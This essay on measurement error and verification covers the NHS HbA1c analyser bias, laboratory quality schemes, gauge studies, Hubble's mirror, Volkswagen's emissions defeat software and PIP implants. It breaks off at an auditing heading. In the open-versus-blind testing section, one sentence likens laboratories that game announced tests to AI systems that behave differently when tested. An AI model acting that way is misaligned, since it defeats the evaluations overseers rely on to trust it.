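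The number of people who needed new tests had reached at least 55,000 by the time of BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*. NHS England had by then confirmed that 16 hospital trusts used the machines, and Healthcare Management's *NHSE reveals 18 trusts with flawed diabetes tests* later listed 18 affected trusts. The NHS recalled the 55,000 for testing, and many of their original diagnoses may have been right, although some accounts, including Freeman's, treat them as misdiagnosed. *Clinical quality in UK laboratory medicine* (Marrington, Freedman and colleagues, 2026) also describes more than 55,000 recalls and says only that "many" diagnoses changed.

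The first report of the fault came in April 2024, according to MHRA's *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025), a notice the UK's medical devices regulator issued in July 2025. Hospital trusts and organisers of external quality assessment, who send laboratories samples with undisclosed values, reported analysers that disagreed with each other, calibration problems, high results on the external samples, and changes in patients' results over time.

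Explanations for the fault differ. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust blamed the manufacturer's supply of calibrator material for results that were slightly too high between 1 July and 22 November 2024, and said a new calibrator had solved the problem. County Durham and Darlington NHS Foundation Trust's *Important information HbA1c blood test accuracy 1 July 22 November 2024* gives the same dates and remedy.

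Freeman summarises three safety notices that Trinity Biotech sent to UK users in autumn 2024. The company described a combination of causes, including carryover, in which traces of one patient's blood contaminate the next sample, and the value it had assigned to its calibrators. All the lots had met its specifications, but the values had been towards the lower limit in earlier lots and had moved towards the upper limit in recent ones. The company said that some laboratories might notice this change when an analyser was not in optimum condition.

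A calibrator can therefore pass every check and still produce misleading results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer allows an error of up to 1.5 mmol/mol in either direction. If one lot is 1.4 too low and the next is 1.4 too high, both are within specification, but a patient's result will rise by 2.8 even if their blood has not changed. A laboratory that compared the new lot only with the old one would find the change but not know how much of it came from each lot.

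The calibrators probably don't explain all of the bias. *SOP for Primary Care for managing patients affected by potentially unreliable HbA1c* (Akinlade, 2025) lists the affected periods at one east London trust as January to March 2024 and August 2024 to January 2025, which begin well before July and continue after November. MHRA also found evidence in July 2025 that the bias might still be occurring in some laboratories, and told users that the manufacturer would clarify how often the machines needed maintenance.

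The analyser's design doesn't seem to make a high bias inevitable. In *Whole Blood Donation Affects the Interpretation of Hemoglobin A1c*, a European reference laboratory calibrated the same model with IFCC reference material and used it as one of its three secondary reference procedures. In a 2026 survey by NGSP, the American programme for standardising HbA1c tests, results from the 46 laboratories with this model were slightly low on average for all five samples. The problem also isn't confined to one manufacturer. In *HbA1C*, Yssel and Wiese told doctors in New Zealand about a separate bias between March and July 2025 in a laboratory that used a Roche test.

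The consequences for patients ranged from an extra blood test to months of unnecessary treatment. The BBC interviewed a 36-year-old woman from Hull who took the maximum dose of the diabetes drug metformin for four months, and had stomach problems and dizziness, before learning that her results might have been wrong. NHS England said the clinical risk was low, because people with a new diagnosis would first receive advice on diet and exercise. It also said diagnoses of type 2 diabetes had risen by 10,000 in 2024, 4% more than expected.

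A rise in diagnoses could have other causes, such as a campaign to test more people. The National Diabetes Audit therefore compares general practices that used an affected laboratory with a control group that did not, and each month with the same month a year earlier. Freeman describes an analysis of this kind that found a spike in diagnoses around July and August 2024 at trusts with Trinity Biotech analysers but not at those with another manufacturer's.

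The PFLM Group, laboratory specialists who advise on the lessons of the incident, gives the most detailed retest figures in *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026). About three-quarters of the 11,000 people in Luton took a new test, and 45% of the new results differed from the old ones by more than the method's tolerance. The diagnosis changed from diabetes to pre-diabetes for 21% of patients and from pre-diabetes to normal for another 21%.

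These percentages probably overstate the effect of the bias. People recalled for a high result tend to have a lower one next time even on a perfect analyser, because some of the first results were high by chance. Some may also have changed their diet or started medication, and Akinlade has instructed family doctors to consider both when they compare the two results. Still, the rise in diagnoses at the affected trusts and the high readings on outside samples make it very unlikely that these effects explain the whole change.

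The east London trust could identify the affected periods, but not what any patient's correct result should have been. Carryover may be part of the reason, since that error depends on whose blood the machine measured just before, whereas a constant bias would have been easy to subtract from the records. The trust instead invited people for retesting if they had a new diagnosis of diabetes and a result between 48 and 55, where a new test was most likely to change the diagnosis. If the new result was below 48, the doctor might have to remove the diagnosis from the patient's records and inform services such as eye screening.

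The trust also told doctors not to diagnose diabetes with its HbA1c test alone until a new analyser arrived, but let them keep using it to monitor people who already had the disease. A doctor monitoring a patient looks mainly at the change between results, where a constant bias cancels out, but the bias in this incident varied.

Because the bias had changed, laboratories could have detected it from their own records. PFLM Group says that very few tracked the average of their patients' results, although doing so would have revealed the problem months earlier. Some also defined acceptable performance by the average of laboratories using the same method instead of by values traceable to the IFCC standard. That average includes any error those laboratories share.

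## Blind samples and outside target values for laboratories

A laboratory that compares its results with those of others using the same method usually gets their average from external quality assessment. In these schemes, an outside body sends many laboratories portions of the same material and scores their results. Belk and Sunderman ran the first one in the United States in 1947. *External quality control in laboratory medicine* (Ricós, Fernández-Calle and colleagues, 2022) reports that Belk and Sunderman sent solutions of nine substances to about 60 laboratories and, on average, judged about 35% of the results satisfactory and about 15% gross errors.

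Such a scheme can reveal errors that a laboratory would never find alone. The errors it reveals depend on where the target value comes from, whether the samples behave like patients' blood, and whether laboratories can tell that a sample is a test.

### One round of external quality assessment

*Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* (Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) describes how INSTAND, a German organisation, prepares samples for the round it runs six times a year for three sex hormones. INSTAND pools serum, the liquid left after blood clots, from many donors. It adds hormones to reach the concentrations it wants, then stabilisers and a preservative, and divides the mixture into 2 ml vials. It confirms that the vials are uniform and that their contents remain stable.

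Organisers process samples in this way because they need a lot of material, often at unhealthy concentrations. MacKenzie and Marrington point out in *Comparisons of real versus synthetic proficiency testing items* (2024) that nobody would be allowed to take a unit of blood from a volunteer with anaemia just to get a sample low in vitamin B12. Yet very high and very low concentrations tend to matter most for patients.

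INSTAND's calibration laboratory then establishes the target value. For testosterone, a technician adds a known mass of testosterone containing heavier carbon atoms to the sample, extracts both forms together and measures their ratio with a mass spectrometer. Any loss during extraction removes the same share of both forms, so the ratio stays the same. The laboratory makes six measurements over three days.

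Each participant receives two vials with different concentrations and has two and a half weeks to test them. It reports its results online, along with the instrument, method and reagent it used, so that INSTAND can compare manufacturers as well as laboratories.

Many schemes score each result with the formula

z = (result − target) / allowed standard deviation

The organiser chooses the allowed standard deviation. If the target for cholesterol is 200 mg/dl and the allowed standard deviation is 4, a result of 206 has a z-score of 1.5. Organisers usually accept scores between −2 and 2, treat a score between 2 and 3 in either direction as a warning, and expect a laboratory to investigate anything larger. Other schemes set a percentage limit instead, such as the German limit of 35% either side of the target for the three hormones.

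After the round, laboratory staff look for the cause of any poor score. Ricós and colleagues pass on advice to plot the deviations over several rounds and to work out whether an error was clerical or came from the method, how it was carried out, or the staff's skills. The next round shows whether the correction worked.

Regulators and accreditation bodies use scores to help decide whether a laboratory is fit to practise, which can discourage organisers from setting hard tests. MacKenzie and Marrington, who work for a British scheme, say that some regulatory programmes need most participants to pass and often achieve this by leaving out difficult samples.

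In *Behind the scenes of EQA*, Buchta, De la Salle and colleagues acknowledge that there is little published evidence that taking part in EQA improves patients' care. They cite a study that used scheme data to estimate how often laboratories would misclassify patients with a suspected heart attack. The estimated rate was 2% for laboratories that failed the scheme's criteria and 0.0001% for those that passed. This suggests that the scores measure something important to patients, but not that the scheme improved any laboratory.

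### Reference targets and peer-group targets

Suppose five laboratories use the same cholesterol method, and an error in the manufacturer's calibrator makes their results 6% too high on average. An organiser sends them a sample with a reference value of 200 mg/dl and scores their results using a standard deviation of 4 mg/dl. The table shows their scores against the reference value and against their own average of 212 mg/dl.

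| Laboratory | Result (mg/dl) | z from reference value | z from group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 211 | 2.75 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 213 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 212 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 214 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 210 | 2.50 | −0.50 |

All five laboratories get at least a warning when scored against the reference target, and three have scores of 3 or more, but all five pass easily when scored against the group average. The group average contains the same shared bias as the individual results, so subtracting it cancels the bias, however many laboratories take part. The same thing happens when the owner of a scale subtracts yesterday's reading from today's.

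If a sixth laboratory uses the same method but has corrected its calibration, it reports 200. The group average falls to 210, and the only accurate laboratory gets a z-score of −2.5, which falls in the warning range.

MacKenzie and Marrington describe a widespread error of this kind in tests for AST and ALT, two enzymes that doctors use to detect liver damage. The enzymes need a form of vitamin B6 to work, so a test that doesn't supply it is likely to read too low in patients who lack the vitamin. The international federation recommends adding it, but in 2023 only about 35% of laboratories in the British scheme followed the recommendation. The rest could agree closely with one another and still underestimate the enzymes in patients who lack B6.

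Peer-group averages are still useful for finding a fault in one laboratory, such as a worn part or a badly stored reagent. They are also cheap, and for most tests there is no alternative. Ricós and colleagues put the number of substances with reference methods at about 110, whereas MacKenzie and Marrington say that "blood tests" cover thousands of different quantities. Procalcitonin, which doctors measure when they suspect a serious bacterial infection, has neither a reference method nor a primary standard, according to Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences and challenges for EQA providers in assessing the commutability*.

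The choice of sample can also force an organiser to use a peer-group target. MacKenzie and Marrington compared HDL cholesterol results on frozen, pooled serum and on fresh serum from single donors. Laboratories that used one manufacturer's reagents agreed well on both, but different methods disagreed much more on the frozen pools than on the fresh serum. An organiser who sends out such pools may have to score each method against its own average, and those scores don't measure accuracy.

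Results from Spain suggest how much difference the target and sample can make. Ricós and colleagues report that in 2018, 90% of participants in the ordinary biochemistry programme, which used freeze-dried samples, met its limits for total error. The society that ran it also ran a programme over four years with reference targets and samples that behaved like patients' blood. In that programme, the different methods agreed well enough to count as standardised for only two of the 18 substances tested. A reader who saw only the 90% figure would probably not expect so few, although the comparison is rough because that figure describes individual laboratories rather than differences between methods.

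### Youden plots

One score can't show whether a laboratory's error is constant or random, but two can give a good indication. Youden, the consultant who collected old values of physical constants, devised a graph for this purpose. Each laboratory measures two similar samples, A and B, and the organiser plots it as a single point, with its deviation on A along the horizontal axis and its deviation on B up the vertical axis. The deviations are

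d_A = b + e_A and d_B = b + e_B

where b is the laboratory's bias and e_A and e_B are its random errors. The bias moves the point equally far in both directions, which takes it along a 45° diagonal. The random errors are usually unequal, and they push the point off the diagonal. The average of the two deviations therefore estimates the bias, while their difference, from which b cancels, reflects only the scatter.

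The three laboratories below are invented, and their deviations are percentages of the target.

| Laboratory | Sample A | Sample B | Average | Difference | Position on the plot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | +6.0 | +5.6 | +5.8 | 0.4 | Far up the diagonal |
| Q | +5.0 | −4.0 | +0.5 | 9.0 | Far off the diagonal |
| R | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.1 | 1.0 | Near the centre |

Laboratory P should check its calibration. Laboratory Q should look for a cause of erratic results, such as a faulty pipette, and recalibrating would probably not help. P and Q would have looked almost the same on sample A alone.

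The plot has the same weakness as a peer-group target if the organiser centres it on the participants' own averages. The five laboratories that all read 6% high would cluster around the centre and look excellent. If the organiser centres the plot on reference values, the whole cluster lies up the diagonal from the centre, clearly showing a shared error.

Two samples are sometimes too few. An erratic laboratory can land on the diagonal by luck, so its staff need to look at several rounds. A systematic error can also resemble scatter if it changes with concentration. In earlier INSTAND rounds, Tosoh's testosterone test gave results that were too low at low concentrations and too high at higher ones. A laboratory that used it to measure one low and one high sample would appear far off the diagonal, although its error was predictable. The organiser could recognise the pattern only by noticing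 that other Tosoh users' results fell in the same place.

### Native and processed samples

A reference target is fair only if the sample is commutable, meaning that it behaves like patients' blood when tested, and processing the sample may prevent this. To check, Vierbaum and colleagues sent laboratories native serum, with no added hormones or stabilisers, alongside INSTAND's usual hormone samples.

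The researchers did this in three rounds in 2020 and 2021. German laboratories received one extra vial in the first round, for progesterone only, and two in each of the others. The serum had to be shipped within 50 hours of donation, and laboratories had three days to measure it, which about 65% of them did. INSTAND's calibration laboratory assigned a reference value to every sample, and the researchers compared each manufacturer's average bias on the two kinds of serum.

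The largest consistent difference was for testosterone on Siemens's Immulite analysers. Their average bias was −3.6% on processed samples but −28.4% on native ones, and the gap was about the same in both rounds that tested it. Processing had apparently added an opposite error that nearly cancelled the real one. A laboratory with this analyser would have looked well calibrated on processed samples, but its readings for patients with a true level of 12 nanomoles per litre would have averaged about 8.6.

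For progesterone on Beckman's Access analysers, the processed samples tended to make performance look worse than it was. A laboratory that adjusted its analyser in response might have made patients' results less accurate. The evidence is weaker here because the difference exceeded the researchers' 20% limit in only one of three rounds.

The comparison can also confirm that an error comes from the test itself. In October 2020, bioMérieux's testosterone test read about 24% low on both native and processed serum, so the samples probably did not cause the error. A year later the bias was smaller than 14%, possibly because the manufacturer had recalibrated the test. If INSTAND had used the average result of bioMérieux users as their target, their shared error would not have affected their scores in either year.

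The study covered 19 combinations of hormone and manufacturer. In nine, the gap between native and processed samples exceeded the limit in at least one round. After considering how much each method's bias varied on native serum, the researchers concluded that the processed samples were very likely unsuitable for two combinations and reached no conclusion on four others. They judged the samples suitable overall. Several of the researchers work for INSTAND, so they were assessing their own organisation's materials. Some manufacturers also had very few users in a round.

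In May 2024, Vierbaum, Kaiser and colleagues made a larger comparison with common blood tests, reported in *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data through the sporadic inclusion* (2026). Nearly 400 laboratories measured two processed samples and native serum from each of four donors. Most of the differences were within the researchers' limits.

The researchers then examined seven batches of processed samples from eight rounds between August 2023 and October 2024, and some had much larger errors. For the enzymatic creatinine test, which doctors use to assess the kidneys, the average bias on Beckman's Olympus AU analysers ranged from −2.7% to +0.3% across the four native sera, but from −6.8% to +23.9% across the processed batches. The problem occurred only in three batches from one supplier, which may have used an additive that interfered with the test. German rules allow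 an error of 20% for creatinine, so a laboratory could have failed because of the sample.

The May 2024 comparison had missed this problem because both of its processed samples came from another supplier. A good result for one batch is therefore weak evidence about the next, and organisers can't repeat such a large comparison for every batch.

Native serum can also give misleading results. For GGT, a liver enzyme, many methods gave results well below the reference value on native serum but not on processed samples. The researchers suspected that some of the enzyme had stopped working during shipment, although their stability tests did not confirm this. If they were right, a stabilised sample might have been the better test.

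Even with a good sample and a reference target, wide limits can let a large error pass. The Immulite bias of −28.4% is within the 35% that German rules allow for testosterone, so a typical user would have passed a test with native serum as well. All five laboratories in the invented example would have met the 13% limit for cholesterol, although an organiser who looked at their results together could still see that they share an error.

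### Open and blind testing

Laboratories in these schemes know which vials are tests but not the target value. Organisers call this open testing. In blind testing, the sample arrives among routine patient samples, typically under an invented patient's name, and the staff don't know it is a test.

Staff who recognise a test sample can improve their score in ways that don't help patients. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, although they normally measure once, which makes them look more precise than they are. Recalibrating the analyser just before the test can also hide a bias, and the paper mentions anecdotal reports of laboratories that stop other work to do this. A laboratory may also give the sample to its best technician, so the score reflects what it can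 do with special effort. The same problem arises with AI systems that behave differently under test.

Hansen, Caudill and Boone compared the two kinds of testing in a study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1985. In 1981, their group at the US Centers for Disease Control sent urine samples to 13 laboratories that served 262 methadone clinics, which treat people addicted to heroin. The laboratories had to identify the drugs in the samples, which included methadone, amphetamines, cocaine and codeine.

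The Los Angeles Times' *Soaring Demand Erodes Drug-Test Labs' Efficiency* (1986) reports that the laboratories were right 98% of the time on average on open samples, with a range from 76% to 100%. On blind samples the average was 69% and the range was 11% to 100%, so the average error rate rose from 2% to 31%. Only six laboratories detected methadone acceptably, and only one or two did so for barbiturates, amphetamines, cocaine, codeine or morphine.

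Peter Bensinger, a drug-testing consultant and former head of the US Drug Enforcement Administration, objected that the results did not describe the tests employers were ordering by 1986. He said laboratories had become more likely to confirm a positive result with a second test and more careful not to switch samples. Boone agreed that conditions had improved since 1981. He still expected laboratories to do worse on blind samples than on open ones, as all types of laboratory had in the past, but admitted that he had no current data.

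The gap is not always so large. *Evaluation of blood lead proficiency testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared an open scheme for blood lead with a double-blind one and found that most differences between the open samples and routine specimens were too small to matter clinically and would probably not have changed whether a laboratory passed. The two studies tested different substances two decades apart, so they can't show why one gap was so much larger. But they suggest that an organiser has to send some blind samples to measure the gap in each field, because a gap found in one may not apply in another.

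Blind testing takes more work than open testing. Someone has to obtain a convincing sample, know exactly what is in it and get it into the laboratory through the usual route. For drug tests, this means acquiring controlled drugs and suitable urine. Of 35 companies that the Los Angeles Times contacted in 1986, only two sent their own blind samples to the laboratories that tested their employees.

To address the problem, US regulations implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 require laboratories to test open samples along with their regular patient workload, using their usual staff and methods, and as many times as they would test a patient's sample. Laboratories must not discuss their results with other laboratories before the reporting deadline or send the samples elsewhere for analysis. A laboratory that intentionally sends samples elsewhere can lose its certificate.

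These rules don't stop staff from recognising a test sample. The person who tests it and the laboratory's director must sign a statement that they treated it as routine work, but that statement is the laboratory's own account. Inspectors can compare it with the analyser's records, which may show repeated measurements but probably not extra care. Parsons and colleagues suggest that occasional blind samples may discourage special treatment.

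## Direct physical measurement in manufacturing

A steel shaft is easier to check than a blood sample because it doesn't spoil, and an inspector can measure it again next week with a different instrument and expect the same result. Manufacturers still make expensive measurement errors, usually because they trusted a single instrument or checked something other than the product customers would use.

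### Measurement systems analysis

When two shafts give different readings, the difference may come from the shafts, the gauge or the person using it. Engineers separate these sources with methods called measurement systems analysis. ASTM's *Standard Guide for Measurement Systems Analysis (MSA)* (2017) compares a measurement system to a manufacturing process that produces numbers, and that process can have faults like any other.

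The best-known method is the gauge repeatability and reproducibility study, or gauge R&R. Suppose three operators each measure the same ten shafts three times, in random order. The model for each of the 90 readings is

reading = shaft's size + operator's bias + repeat error

Repeatability is the variation when one operator measures the same shaft again under the same conditions. Reproducibility is the variation among the operators' averages. If the three terms are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, so an engineer can work out how much each one contributes. These results are invented:

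| Source of variation | Standard deviation (mm) | Share of total variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences among shafts | 0.0060 | 99.31% |
| Differences among operators | 0.0003 | 0.25% |
| Repeated readings | 0.0004 | 0.44% |

This gauge looks excellent, since it and its operators account for less than 1% of the variance. But suppose it reads 0.020 mm low for everybody. The error cancels out of the differences between readings, so the table comes out exactly the same. The model also leaves no room for such an error, because it assumes that the operators' personal biases average zero. ASTM treats a bias that all operators share as a separate problem that needs a separate study. (The same is true if the "operators" are AI models that grade answers.)

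A gauge R&R study can make a poor gauge look good. If the divisions on the scale are too coarse, an operator gets the same reading every time, which looks like perfect repeatability. ASTM's rule of thumb is that the smallest division should be no more than 0.6 times the process's standard deviation, or 0.0036 mm for these shafts.

To find the bias, an inspector needs a master, which is a part of known size. The calculation is the same as in the bias check on an HbA1c analyser. If a calibration laboratory has measured a master shaft as 20.000 mm, and ten readings on the factory's gauge average 19.980 mm, the estimated bias is −0.020 mm. If the standard deviation between readings is only 0.0004 mm, this bias is far too large to be due to chance. ASTM points out that a study may fail to detect a bias because its sample is too small.

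Linearity is how much bias changes with the size of the part, and an inspector checks it by measuring several masters of different sizes. Stability is how much bias changes over time, and an inspector checks it by measuring the same master at intervals.

A calibrated gauge can still give biased readings. *Measurement Process Characterization*, a handbook chapter from NIST, the US national measurement institute, gives temperature as the main example. A 20 mm steel shaft that is still 20 °C warmer than the room after machining is nearly 0.005 mm wider than it will be when it cools. Checking the gauge against a master kept at room temperature won't reveal this error, because the master hasn't expanded. A reference material that lacks commutability has a similar limitation in medicine, because it doesn't respond to measurement the way patient samples do.

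### A worked example

Suppose a customer orders shafts with a diameter of 20.000 mm and accepts any between 19.970 and 20.030 mm. The shafts' diameters have a standard deviation of 0.006 mm. The engineer adjusts the lathe until the gauge shows an average of 20.000 mm, but the gauge reads 0.020 mm low, so the true average is 20.020 mm.

Before production starts, the engineer calculates the capability index Cpk, which compares the tolerance with the process's natural variation. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* defines it as the smaller of

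(upper limit − mean) / 3σ and (mean − lower limit) / 3σ

where σ is the process's standard deviation. A Cpk of 1 means that the nearest limit is three standard deviations from the mean. NIST describes a process with a Cpk of 0.67 as not good and would like to see at least 1.0. The gauge's own scatter is too small to matter here, so the results are:

| | On the gauge's readings | In truth |
| --- | --- | --- |
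| Mean diameter (mm) | 20.000 | 20.020 |
| Distance to nearest limit (mm) | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Cpk | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| Shafts outside the tolerance | Less than 1 in a million | About 4.8%, nearly all too large |

The factory cannot detect the problem with this gauge alone. If an inspector plots averages of five shafts on a control chart, the limits are about 19.992 and 20.008 mm, and the averages stay between them. In the glucose example, centring the chart on a value established by someone else would have exposed the bias. Here, centring it on the target size of 20.000 mm in the customer's drawing makes no difference, because the engineer has already used the faulty gauge to make the readings match that target.

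Measuring every shaft doesn't help either. A shaft of 20.035 mm is too large, but the gauge shows 20.015 mm and the inspector passes it. The inspector would reject a shaft as too large only if its true diameter were above 20.050 mm, which is five standard deviations above the true mean.

The factory will probably learn of the error when the customer can't fit some of the shafts into their bearings. A bias study would have found the error in a few minutes. The engineer could then have moved the lathe's setting by 0.020 mm, which would have made the true Cpk 1.67. The lathe was already precise enough, so buying a better one would not have solved the problem.

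### The Hubble Space Telescope

A similar mistake spoiled the first images from the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA launched the telescope in April 1990 and found within two months that it could not focus properly. It should have concentrated 70% of a star's light within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds, but the actual radius was 0.7. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) describes how a board of investigation traced the fault to the 2.4-metre primary mirror, which the Perkin-Elmer Corporation had finished polishing in 1981.

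Opticians shape such a mirror in many small steps. They reflect light off the surface to find where it departs from the intended shape, polish away a little glass there, and test it again. Hubble's mirror was hard to test directly because it had to curve slightly differently from a sphere. The opticians therefore used a null corrector, a device that alters the light so that a mirror of the right shape looks like a perfect sphere. Because they polished the mirror until it passed this test, any error in the null corrector would be polished into the glass.

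Earlier null correctors contained only lenses. Perkin-Elmer decided that this type was not precise enough and built a new one, the reflective null corrector, from two small mirrors and a lens. The spacing between these parts had to be correct to 0.01 mm. Technicians set it with metal rods of known length, using an instrument that finds the end of a rod by bouncing light off it.

A cap with a small hole fitted over the end of the rod to keep the light centred. The cap had a non-reflecting coating, but a little of it had broken away beside the hole. The operator appears to have focused on this exposed patch instead of the end of the rod. The lens then ended up 1.3 mm too far from the lower mirror, 130 times the permitted error.

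The evidence for the wrong spacing is very strong. The device was still in the test chamber in 1990, apparently unchanged, and the board measured the gap by two methods. An error of 1.3 mm also accounted for the blurring in Hubble's images. The explanation involving the cap is less certain because the records were missing, although the board reproduced the mistake in a laboratory and found it easy to make. The technicians also had a warning at the time, when they ran out of room to adjust the lens and had to insert spacers to move it far enough.

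The opticians then polished the mirror to match the faulty template. It matched to within 0.014 wavelengths of light, which was better than the contract required, but its error compared with the correct shape was about 0.4 wavelengths, almost 30 times as large. More polishing would only have brought the mirror closer to the template.

### The warnings from two other instruments

Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments that showed something was wrong.

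One was the inverse null corrector, which imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror. When technicians placed it under the reflective null corrector, they should have seen a pattern of straight lines. Instead, they saw the distortion that a wrongly shaped mirror would produce, both then and each time they used the inverse null corrector to align the equipment. They blamed the distortion on spacing errors in the inverse null corrector.

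The other was a null corrector of the older, lens-only type. Technicians used it in 1981 to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror, and it also showed the distortion. Perkin-Elmer dismissed this result because it considered the instrument less precise than the new one. According to the board's chairman, Lew Allen, senior staff had attributed the data to faulty test equipment (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

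The company was right to prefer its most precise instrument for the final polishing, and a disagreement between two instruments doesn't show which is wrong. But a less precise instrument can still detect a large error. The board later found that the lens-only corrector was accurate to 0.02 wavelengths and the inverse null corrector to 0.14. The mirror's error was about 20 times the first figure and three times the second.

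The two instruments also had different designs, so separate faults were unlikely to make both show the same kind of distortion. Measuring the spacing again would have settled the matter. Perkin-Elmer had designed the reflective null corrector to allow this at any time, but the longer rod that Hubble's mirror required would not fit into the assembled device. Nobody made a shorter or two-piece rod or measured the spacing again.

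The project rejected other checks through the same reasoning about precision. A full test of the assembled telescope might have needed two more mirrors at least as large as Hubble's own and might have cost about as much as the whole optical assembly. A much simpler test would have revealed an error this large, and an advisory group had recommended simple tests for that purpose, but the managers believed that any test less accurate than the full one would be pointless. Eastman Kodak had also made a backup mirror and tested it by different methods, but no one used that mirror or its test equipment to check Perkin-Elmer's work.

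The way the company and NASA organised the work is part of the explanation. The division that polished the mirror kept quality assurance staff out of the area where technicians assembled the test equipment. These staff weren't experts in optics, and they reported to the project's manager, who was under pressure over cost and delays. Some people in the division were deeply worried about the conflicting data and told the division's manager, but the board found no sign that their concerns went any further. The scientists who had designed the null correctors never saw the results.

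Perkin-Elmer therefore had working independent checks, but no rule requiring anyone to explain a disagreement before polishing continued. Without such a rule, people tend to trust the instrument they already rely on and look for faults in the other one. In practice, an independent check is useful only if the project decides beforehand how large a difference should stop the work and who, outside the team, must approve restarting it. The board recommended that quality assurance staff have clear authority to stop work and a separate line to senior management. It also acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight and that the project faced many other crises at the time.

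The faulty null corrector later proved useful because it was one of the few direct records of the mirror's actual shape, so the board forbade any test that might disturb it. Opticians who know a systematic error precisely can design optics with the opposite error, and astronauts installed such optics in December 1993.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Hubble's test equipment was faulty by accident. The laboratory instruments used to test Volkswagen's cars were accurate, but the company had designed the cars to behave differently during the test.

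American regulators check a car's emissions by running it on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern is published, so a car's software can detect it. In a notice of violation in September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) described how Volkswagen's software did this from inputs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test but made them less effective on the road, where the cars released far more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are harmful to breathe and contribute to smog.

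No laboratory could reveal this by repeating the test. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University put portable instruments on three diesel cars and drove them around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the study. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars in its laboratory. The limit for NOx was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

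| Car | NOx in the laboratory (g/km) | NOx on the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C | Not tested | At or below the limit, except on a hilly route, where it was about 10 times the limit |

Cars A and B comfortably passed in the regulator's laboratory, so the researchers considered whether instrument error, faults in the cars or cold engines could explain the high figures on the road. They had compared the portable instruments with the laboratory's own equipment during tests on the rollers, and had checked each car for fault codes and found none. Cold engines produce more NOx, but the cars were already warm when each road test began, which should have made their emissions lower.

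Real driving also differs from the laboratory pattern, and this explanation was harder to rule out. Earlier European research had found diesel cars emitting four to seven times the limits on the road, so a high result alone did not prove cheating. Car B averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but it was below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h. Thompson and colleagues did not name the manufacturers or accuse anyone of fraud, and they limited their conclusions to the three cars.

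The study found a large disagreement between two good measurements but did not explain it. The California regulator pursued the question, and Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had installed the software. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) then identified cars A and B as Volkswagens. Unlike in the Hubble case, an outside body with legal power over the manufacturer held it responsible for explaining the disagreement.

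The check was also cheap. The project's award was about $69,000, just over a third of what the researchers first proposed, according to slides by CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre. CAFEE also wrote that "serendipity played a major role", which suggests that regulators should not rely on chance for such studies.

European officials were already preparing to add road tests to the approval of new cars. ICCT (2014) combined results from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, and most of its European data came from members of the group working on this change. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. Traffic, hills and weather vary from trip to trip, which makes a road test harder for a car's software to recognise but also harder to repeat exactly. Laboratory tests therefore remain useful for comparing cars.

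### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its inspectors more simply, because they never tested the product. PIP had approval to fill its breast implants with medical-grade silicone gel, but for years it filled most of them with a cheaper industrial gel. Several hundred thousand women around the world received the implants.

Under European law, an implant manufacturer hired a notified body, a private organisation authorised by a government to assess medical devices. The law did not require a government laboratory to test each model. PIP chose the German company TÜV Rheinland, which examined PIP's design documents and its quality system, the procedures and records meant to ensure that every implant matched the approved design. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the company visited PIP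 eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance. It did not inspect PIP's business records or have the implants tested.

PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors. Staff knew about each visit in advance, so they had time to do this. The auditors could confirm that the company's documents described an acceptable gel and agreed with one another. But PIP had written all of them, so their agreement was no evidence of what was in the implants. After reports of an unusually high number of ruptures, the French medicines regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and found the unapproved gel.

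The court held that the rules then in force did not give notified bodies a general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. They had to take such steps only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A manufacturer that controlled what its auditors saw could therefore avoid these checks by hiding such evidence.

The European Commission had already begun to close this gap in September 2013, when it recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits at least once every three years and check recently made devices against the approved design. The *Medical Device Regulation*, which has applied since May 2021, turned this advice into law, although it requires unannounced visits only once every five years. During a visit, the notified body must test a sample of devices or take one from the production line. It may also test devices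 from the market, which the manufacturer has had no chance to select.

A laboratory test covers only the implants that the auditors sample, so a dishonest company could still use the wrong gel in others. For the highest-risk devices, including breast implants, the regulation therefore also requires the notified body, where appropriate, to compare the amount of material that the manufacturer bought or made with the number of finished devices. If a company has sold 100,000 implants but bought enough approved gel for only 20,000, the rest must contain something else. The supplier's invoices will show the shortfall even if every document inside the factory is in order.

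## Transaction records and outside confirmation in auditing

Financial auditors also rely on records that a company can't easily falsify, such as its suppliers' invoices. Investors and lenders judge a company's managers by accounts that the managers themselves prepare, so an auditor can't simply accept those accounts. Because an auditor can't measure last year's sales again, as an inspector can measure a shaft, the auditor has to look for evidence of those sales outside the company or in its warehouse.

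### Why false books can balance
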